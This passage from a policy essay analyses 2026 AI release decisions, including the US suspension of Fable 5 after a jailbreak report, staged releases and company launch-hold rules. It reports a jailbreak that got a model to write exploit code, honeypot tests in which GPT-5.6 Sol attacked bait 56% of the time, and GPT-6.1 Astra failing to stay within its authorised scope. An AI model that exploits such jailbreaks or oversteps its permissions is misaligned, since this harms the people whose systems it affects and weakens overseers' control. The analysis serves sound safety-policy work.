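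| 26 June | The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The newsletter *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* gives the time of Amazon's report. Willison (2026), a programmer, recorded the time of the cut-off by sending the model a short message every minute until it stopped responding.

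The letter ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

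Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others reached it too. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. More than 100 security specialists eventually signed an open letter making much the same argument.

### The government's reasons

Officials disclosed little about why they acted. The Commerce Department's letter cited a rule about military intelligence and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It did not explain how the models would help a foreign military, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

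*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest defence, which came from David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official gave Politico a similar account, saying that officials spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before they turned to export controls.

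If that is true, Anthropic could have avoided the ban by acting on the request. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its two public accounts. In both, it claims that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak by the evening of 12 June, which may explain why it was reluctant to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, without the usual public consultation. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But users of Fable 5 receive only answers to their questions, not the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers.

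The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access by foreigners, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, and the department could cite that risk. But the risk exists for every capable model on the market and has little to do with the jailbreak. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to a few countries, including China and Russia, while the ban covered foreigners from every country.

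### What the suspension achieved

Anthropic used the wait to train a new classifier with the government's help. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that answers in the remaining cases may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic did not publish the number of extra blocks, but even a low rate could affect many people because attacks are rare. If one programming request in 10,000 were an attack and the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the others, it would block about 100 more harmless requests for each attack attempted.

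The new classifier's benefit is less clear because when it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the classifier barely changes what an attacker can learn from the tasks in Amazon's report. It may still limit attackers on similar tasks that Fable 5 does better than Opus 4.8.

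Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary, and CAISI has stopped publishing its own research. If it is accurate, it undermines the case for the long suspension, because the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the ban began.

The dispute led to a useful proposal for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Developers and officials had no agreed way to do this, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria, and the last column shows how they apply to Amazon's technique, based on Anthropic's description of it.

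| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Low, since it mainly found flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort an attack would then take | Possibly high, since a simple request was enough |
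| Discoverability | How easily other people could find it | Possibly high, since asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try |

The proposal does not yet explain how to combine the four scores. Adding them would make this jailbreak look moderately serious, while multiplying them would make it look minor. Multiplying seems more accurate here, because an easy method does little harm if it gives attackers nothing new.

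The wait caused considerable disruption. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every system that used it and switch to another model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that they might also need to review the replacement. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and partners abroad waited longer. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

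A short suspension could still have been reasonable. Suppose that a day without the model does 10 units of harm and that a serious jailbreak would do 200 units of harm a day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious. An official who has just heard about the jailbreak from a credible company might put that chance at 20%. Once tests show that much weaker models can do the same things, that estimate might fall to 2%, and the model should go back online.

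That test required only running the same tasks on models that anyone could use, and Anthropic said on the day of the ban that it had already confirmed that others, including GPT-5.5, had this level of capability. Officials were right not to rely on the company's word alone, but CAISI could probably have repeated the work in a few days. The public evidence therefore supports a pause of several days, perhaps limited to cybersecurity requests, but not the nearly three weeks that most users went without either model, unless officials knew of an undisclosed danger.

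Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick got some lasting concessions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate future launches with the government, report malicious use and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. It also offered government testers computing power, staff to work alongside them and earlier access to its models and safeguards. These measures could improve the next review, but Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this without a ban.

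The ban may also discourage companies from reporting faults. Amazon's researchers acted as outside testers should, and their report led to the worldwide withdrawal of a product in which Amazon has a large financial interest. The next company to find a narrow jailbreak may tell only the developer. The Atlantic Council raises a similar concern about what developers will tell CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a ban.

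### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable 5 ban, and had let officials preview what it could do. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick about it on 24 June. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small, government-approved group. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

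OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part. Officials may have been able to veto each customer, or they may only have received a list, which would have given them much less control.

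Altman told staff that the company would prefer a different arrangement in the long term, and publicly called this one "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company nonetheless gave a safety reason for the phased release, acknowledging that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold.

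Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. The restriction had lasted 13 days.

The delay did fairly little harm, because nobody had yet built GPT-5.6 into a product and earlier models remained available. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. Amodei thinks Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months, and thirteen days is about 4% to 7% of that gap. A single delay of that length would hardly affect the competition, but repeated ones could, and a company that cannot predict them may find it hard to plan a launch.

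Axios's source said the government intervened because the model had capabilities like those of Mythos and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. That is a sensible reason to run more tests, but the public does not know which tests officials ran, whether they found a fault, or what the model had to do to pass.

The model still had one serious fault after the wait. In OpenAI's later honeypot tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait 56% of the time without its production safeguards, so three tests would have had a 91% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. OpenAI built these tests only after the Hugging Face break-in, which began two days after the public launch. The review seems to have focused on people who might misuse the model. Officials could have learned more from a few hours studying how the model behaved by itself than from another month of the same work.

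Officials were reasonable to ask for a short wait, given what they feared. Whether the full 13 days were worthwhile depends on tests that nobody has described publicly.

### Informal requests and quick action

Critics from different political camps saw the voluntary programme as compulsory in practice. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a licensing system in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the ban on Fable 5 implicitly threatened every other developer. A company that has just seen a rival lose its main product will probably agree to a government request.

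The threat may explain why OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly objected to. But it cannot fully explain the company's cooperation, because OpenAI was already working with officials before the ban.

The lack of written standards also makes favouritism hard to detect. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. According to Steptoe, Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution.

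The blog post *Fables* pointed out that the request to OpenAI two weeks later makes pure hostility toward Anthropic less likely. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic got an order with a deadline of hours and lost them all. The difference may be because Fable 5 was already public, or because Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw it. Without a written standard, outsiders cannot rule out a worse explanation.

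The argument for acting quickly is that attackers can use a jailbreak within hours and nobody can take back what they learn. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a fast, broad suspension as the cautious choice, in which the government stops access first and settles the technical dispute later. Congress had given officials no better tool, and a model can go from first tests to public release in far less time than it takes to pass a law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

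This argument justifies a fast order, but not an unexplained one. An official who can write a letter in an afternoon can add a paragraph explaining what the jailbreak does and which test would settle the matter. The order could also lapse after a week unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These changes would have given Anthropic a clear way to end the ban without slowing the response on 12 June.

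The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) sees both cases as part of a shift towards oversight through existing powers and informal coordination. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy". Under an informal system, officials can adjust a request as they learn more, and a company can agree to it without admitting that its product is dangerous. But such a system depends on the judgement of whoever holds office, and it leaves few records for their successors to learn from.

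Anthropic wants the government to be able to block the launch of unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived. Several bills would create such a process.

### The European Union's power to restrict a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The measure is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

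The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and then make those commitments binding. Normally, the developer has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, and the Commission must give its exact grounds. In urgent cases, it can act without waiting for a response.

Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The normal procedure would therefore have been too slow for officials who believed attackers could use the jailbreak immediately, and they would have needed the exception for urgent cases. Anthropic would still have received written reasons that it could challenge in court.

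The EU's power also covers more dangers than the American order does, including biological weapons and loss of control over a model. But neither the Act nor the American order requires a developer to get approval before launching a general-purpose model. The Commission would usually act once people were already using the model, and its order would apply only within the EU.

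## Releasing in stages

The US government's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly about when the public could use a model. A developer can also control how many people use it at first. In a staged release, the developer gives a technology to a small group, watches for trouble and widens access only if the results are good. Some users benefit early, and the developer can keep testing under real conditions while relatively few people are exposed to any fault it missed.

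### How stages extend a test

Before the release starts, the developer should decide who gets access first, which signs of harm would stop the release, how long to watch for them, and who can widen or withdraw access. If it leaves these decisions until later, people who have promised a launch date will tend to interpret ambiguous results in favour of launching.

The main benefit of releasing in stages is a much larger test than the developer could run alone. In the earlier example, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure. If 1,000 early users then use the product 30 times each without a failure, that upper limit falls to about one in 10,000. If the fault appears once in 1,000 uses, the early users will run into it about 30 times.

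Staged release works only under certain conditions:

- The first group must resemble later users. If a fault affects only old computers and all the early users have new ones, the first stage will never reveal it.
- Harm must show quickly. The wire in the W47 warhead became brittle in storage, so a month's trial on one submarine would probably have found nothing.
- The developer must be able to withdraw access. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

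A leak can shorten the time available to study a system between stages. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which also notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or even years.

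The first users take a risk on behalf of everyone who waits, so they should know about it and be able to recover from a failure. Requiring that they can recover may make them less representative of all users. A hospital that could not recover from a failure should not go first, but a trial without hospitals may miss faults that occur only on their systems. One solution would be to try the product on a hospital's spare computers.

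### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released an update without staging it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer to look for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect more but an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.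 New detection rules, which tell the sensor what behaviour to look for, skipped these stages.

The company sent out rules quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and a rule that arrives a week late may be useless. It also classified the rules as configuration data instead of program code, which probably made them seem less dangerous.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value,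 it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

A program called the Content Validator checked each rule before release. It was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved a rule that the sensor could not handle. CrowdStrike relied on the validator, on a stress test from March and on four earlier rules of this type that had worked. Those four rules, like the 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger, had not involved the conditions that later caused failure. Running the new rule on a single ordinary computer would probably have exposed the fault.

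CrowdStrike distributed the update for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors to be back online.

CrowdStrike then made the sensor check the length of its list, corrected the validator and began testing every new rule. These changes deal with this fault and others like it. The company also began sending rules to a small group first and then to larger and larger ones, waiting at each step, which limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. Customers can now choose when and where to install new rules, and CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

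### The same fault on 1% of machines

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a random 1% of those 8.5 million machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the other 8.4 million would have been spared. A first group of 850 would have revealed the fault just as well, because it crashed machines soon after the update arrived.

A larger first group makes rarer faults easier to detect. Suppose one machine in 10,000 crashes each hour for unrelated reasons. CrowdStrike would then expect eight or nine crashes an hour among the 85,000. If it stopped the release at 20 crashes in an hour, it would stop only about one harmless update in 2,000 by chance. A fault that crashed one machine in 1,000 would add about 85 crashes, so CrowdStrike would almost certainly stop the release.

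If the update caused no failures in the first group, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one machine in 28,000, or 300 of the full 8.5 million. A 1% stage with no failures gives a limit of about 300 failures in total, however many machines there are, provided that the first group is a random sample and the fault appears within the hour.

The release should also stop after the hour unless there is evidence that the first machines are still working. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the real update. If the second stage had started automatically after 60 minutes and the staff had been no faster, many more machines would still have received the update. A crashed computer may not be able to report its own crash, so the monitoring system has to treat a lack of reports as a warning.

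Waiting an hour leaves 99% of customers without the new rule during that hour. If one update in 10,000 had a fault this bad, the wait would prevent an average of about 840 crashes per update. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, the wait is worthwhile unless attackers would use that hour to break into more than 840 machines that the rule would have protected. A fast-spreading attack could do that, and a shorter wait would make sense in that case. On 19 July, an hour's delay would have done very little harm, since the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

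### GPT-2

The best-known early case of staged release in AI is OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February, the company withheld the full model and published a much smaller one (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

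OpenAI then published larger versions one at a time. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Date (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It had no evidence from public use |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already build a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
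| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it could not withdraw any version. It limited the risk by releasing weaker models first. This works if misuse of a small model gives warning of how people would misuse a large one, but it fails if a dangerous ability appears only in the largest model. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by giving the unreleased versions to outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the project, presents the time between releases as a chance to analyse the risks and benefits of each larger model.

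Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

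OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The difference matters because most text comes from people. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a website, and a detector caught 95% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. Because detection was unreliable and spammers don't disclose their tools, the lack of evidence of misuse was only mildly reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

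MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some AI researchers thought the delay in releasing GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The feared wave of abuse did not appear during the nine-month delay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz now calls GPT-2 harmless, but adds in *Claude Mythos* that the concern was highly reasonable at the time. The delay seems to have done little harm, but holding the model back for another year would have achieved very little once several other groups could build the same one.

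### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. About 50 partners took part at first.

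Glasswing's first stage was mainly meant to give defenders time. Its partners were large companies with a strong interest in defence, so their good behaviour was poor evidence of what criminals would do with the model. In CrowdStrike's new system, by contrast, a first stage without problems is evidence that the next one will be safe.

Anthropic had also launched Mythos Preview to its first group before announcing it on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post, points out that the launch partners had access weeks earlier and argues that an accident at companies of that size could have spread very far. Tech Trenches, another critic's blog, claims that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. If so, Anthropic did not fully control who was in its first group.

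Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Repairs there went much more slowly.

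| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Someone has to reproduce each flaw, write a report and design a fix that does not break anything else. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. Some maintainers were already busy with false reports written by AI and asked Anthropic to slow down. The company expected many more fixes soon, because most of the flaws were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication.

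Later counts showed disappointingly few repairs. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws of all severities. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found in early September that the company reported 26,153 findings and had put 2,736 of them on the ledger. Maintainers had repaired 202, and another 2,096 were listed as reported but not repaired. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity had counted only 217 repairs by 11 November.

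The project achieved more than these figures show. They appear to leave out repairs that partners made to their own software, since Mozilla's 271 alone would exceed the total. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. But even if the true number of open-source repairs were five times as high, more than half of the reported flaws would still have been unrepaired seven months after the project began.

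By Anthropic's account, verifying, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Access to the strongest model was a smaller obstacle. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold openly, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Their staff knew the code and could change it without asking anyone. Paying maintainers might therefore do more for open-source software than another month of scanning.

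### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic made a model of this class generally available in June, when it launched Fable 5 with stronger cyber safeguards. In October, Dario Amodei defended the delay, saying that Anthropic had had such models since February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over an AI safety bill it had drafted.

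The claim is plausible, since four months is a long time in such a close race. But the size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate, and Anthropic's annualized revenue still more than tripled between February and May. Anthropic's staff were also using an early version of the model during part of this time, so the company kept some of the advantage in its own research.

Critics suspect motives other than safety. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether talk of danger is mostly marketing, or a cover for not having enough computing power to serve the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that Anthropic added some guardrails and then sold the model anyway. He also notes that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic.

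A warning can be true even if it is also good publicity. The repairs to Firefox are hard to explain as marketing, and GPT-2 never produced comparable evidence of danger. A shortage of computing power could have contributed to the delay, but it would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain widely used software as its first users. A staged release is also supposed to include adding safeguards before wider access. It is fair to ask whether those safeguards were good enough, and the US government did so within days, when it forced Anthropic to suspend the model.

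That suspension did show that Anthropic could withdraw access. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, while new ones in Anthropic's own products ran on another model. A company is more likely to withdraw a model promptly if users can switch to another.

### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but limited its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Most customers could therefore use it for writing, research and ordinary programming without waiting for OpenAI to decide who should have access to the model's hacking capabilities. Anthropic had split its June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a similar way, but for the two months before that it had held back all of Mythos Preview.

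The disadvantage is that the restricted abilities are still inside the public model. An outsider had to break into an account or a server to use Mythos Preview, whereas anyone with an Astra account can try a jailbreak. Astra's refusals and classifiers should stop most attempts, and OpenAI can block accounts that keep trying. But an attacker who succeeds once may get a working exploit, which they would still have after OpenAI closed their account.

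The small group of testers can show whether the cyber functions are useful and whether the model goes beyond its instructions during real security work. Like Glasswing's partners, they reveal little about misuse, because OpenAI chose people it trusted. Before widening access to people it has not vetted, OpenAI needs evidence from attacks on its safeguards as well as a record without problems from the first group.

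The restriction also disrupts the daily work of security teams outside the chosen group, who have no easy way around Astra's extra checks when these block legitimate defensive tasks. Giving such teams access after checking who they are would help, but each added organisation is another place from which an attacker could steal a login.

### Who waits and who catches up

A staged release may give those who get access first an advantage over those who wait. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies and a major bank. Big Technology asks who benefits most when a few dominant firms get the most capable models. In one example from Anthropic's own update, a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This helped the bank and its customer, but a bank outside the programme could not use the same tool.

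The best defence of the choice is that a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a small charity benefits as much as a bank. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organisations makes sense if only a few can have access.

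This defence is weaker for software that only one organisation uses. Repairing Firefox does not fix flaws in a hospital's own booking system or a government's own tax database. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number, and most countries had no organisation in the June group. Companies also do not always choose the first group alone. US officials, for example, had a say in who got GPT-5.6.

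Small defenders can even be worse off for a while. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, said in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that attackers can use a newly released repair as a "complete blueprint". The repair shows what was wrong, and anyone who has not installed it is still vulnerable. A large company may install repairs within days, while a small one with a single technician may take months. In April, IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) had already reported the alliance's warning that security teams would probably be overwhelmed. But if attackers are about to get similar models, leaving the flaws unrepaired would not keep small defenders safer for long.

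They may not have to wait long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. By October it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. A single freely available model is enough to end much of the defenders' head start, even if it is not yet the broad spread that Anthropic predicted.

Repairing most of a system's flaws may not keep a determined attacker out. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws and defenders have a 90% chance of repairing each one before a rival model appears. They have only about a 35% chance of repairing all ten. The work is still worth doing, because the remaining flaws may be harder to find or exploit.

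A developer that holds back a model to give defenders time should count the repairs users have installed, not just the flaws it has found. It could tie each wider release to a target, such as users having installed repairs for 80% of the most serious reported flaws, and spend more on repairs if progress falls behind. If a rival releases a similar model first, holding back the original does much less to stop attackers, and it leaves defenders who don't yet have access without a tool their attackers may already have.

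## Rules that hold back a launch until checks are done

A target that must be met before access is widened, such as users having repaired 80% of the reported flaws, only helps if the developer keeps to it when a rival launches or customers complain. Companies usually promise to wait long before they know how much they will lose by waiting, and most can cancel the promise themselves. Outsiders therefore need a reason to believe that a company will hold back a launch when it is under pressure to go ahead.

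### What makes a hold credible

A hold is more credible if:

- the company writes down what would stop the launch before it sees the results;
- someone who is not responsible for launching on time can stop it;
- the company records each exception, the reason for it and who allowed it;
- someone outside the company can check that the hold took place and why it ended.

A team that has already seen its test results can often find a standard they meet. Suppose a company runs three independent tests, each of which catches a dangerous model 60% of the time. If a model must pass all three, a dangerous one gets through 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the company decides afterwards that one pass is enough, a dangerous model gets through 78% of the time. The FDA avoided this problem by publishing its two-month rule for Covid-19 vaccines a month before Pfizer announced its results.

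The person who can stop a launch also has to be told about problems. NASA's launch director had the authority to keep Challenger on the ground, but nobody told him about the engineers' objection.

Some exceptions are sensible, because no one can foresee every case when writing a rule. But counting the exceptions helps show whether the rule still works. Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint six times, and a count of those waivers would have shown that the constraint was no longer holding back any launches.

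### The exceptions in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its risk levels before testing, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a particular model. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee can delay a release. Its members are not on the launch team, but they are directors of a company that profits from launching.

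In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to the framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

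As in the earlier race example, this is sound only if the rival's harm would replace OpenAI's instead of adding to it. The conditions limit the damage, and the public announcement would leave a record of the exception. But if every developer adopted this clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, describes the original September 2023 version, which barred the company from releasing a model it found too risky until it had sufficient protections. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made its unconditional pledge to pause conditional, so that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone while others raced ahead. The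 company now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Hegseth issued his ultimatum to Anthropic also on 24 February, but it concerned two other restrictions, which the company kept.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause would only give the lead to a less careful company. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. If a lead of a few months, the usual gap between the leading American companies, is not significant, the condition for pausing will hardly ever apply. Anthropic nonetheless delayed training in November, so the policy is not a complete guide to what it will do.

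A company may have good reasons to revise its rules. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and then improves. He warned that mature risk management could take decades to develop, and suggested that critics focus less on a policy's rigor and more on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve its open questions.

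It is hard to tell whether a developer is changing its safety rules to improve them or to avoid following them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had not fully kept this promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. It had not included the detailed warning signs it originally promised. The main version history did not mention the dropped promise, but a linked document showing the changes did.

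If a company weakens its launch standard, the weaker standard should apply only to models whose testing has not yet begun. Companies could then revise their standards as they learn from experience, but could not weaken one because a model had failed it.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal alignment tests. A model with this fault might change one program without permission when asked to repair another.

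The decision compares well with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI launched despite its expert testers' doubts. This time, researchers' concerns stopped a planned release of a flagship model. But OpenAI was already under pressure after the incident of 20 September, and it is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped the launch without that pressure.

The public does not know how often the model overstepped, what rate OpenAI would have accepted or, most importantly, whether it had set that rate beforehand. If it had, the hold is evidence that OpenAI's rules work; otherwise, it is evidence of good judgement on one occasion, which later executives may not share.

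Ending such a hold takes much more evidence than starting it. A handful of failures can justify keeping a model back. But to show with 95% confidence that a repaired model oversteps in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, by the rule of three. The model must also not recognise these tasks as tests. OpenAI could publish the standard it will use without revealing anything that would help a rival or an attacker.

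### Anthropic's three measures

On 30 November 2026, Amodei described three separate delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| What Anthropic delayed | Why | When the delay ends |
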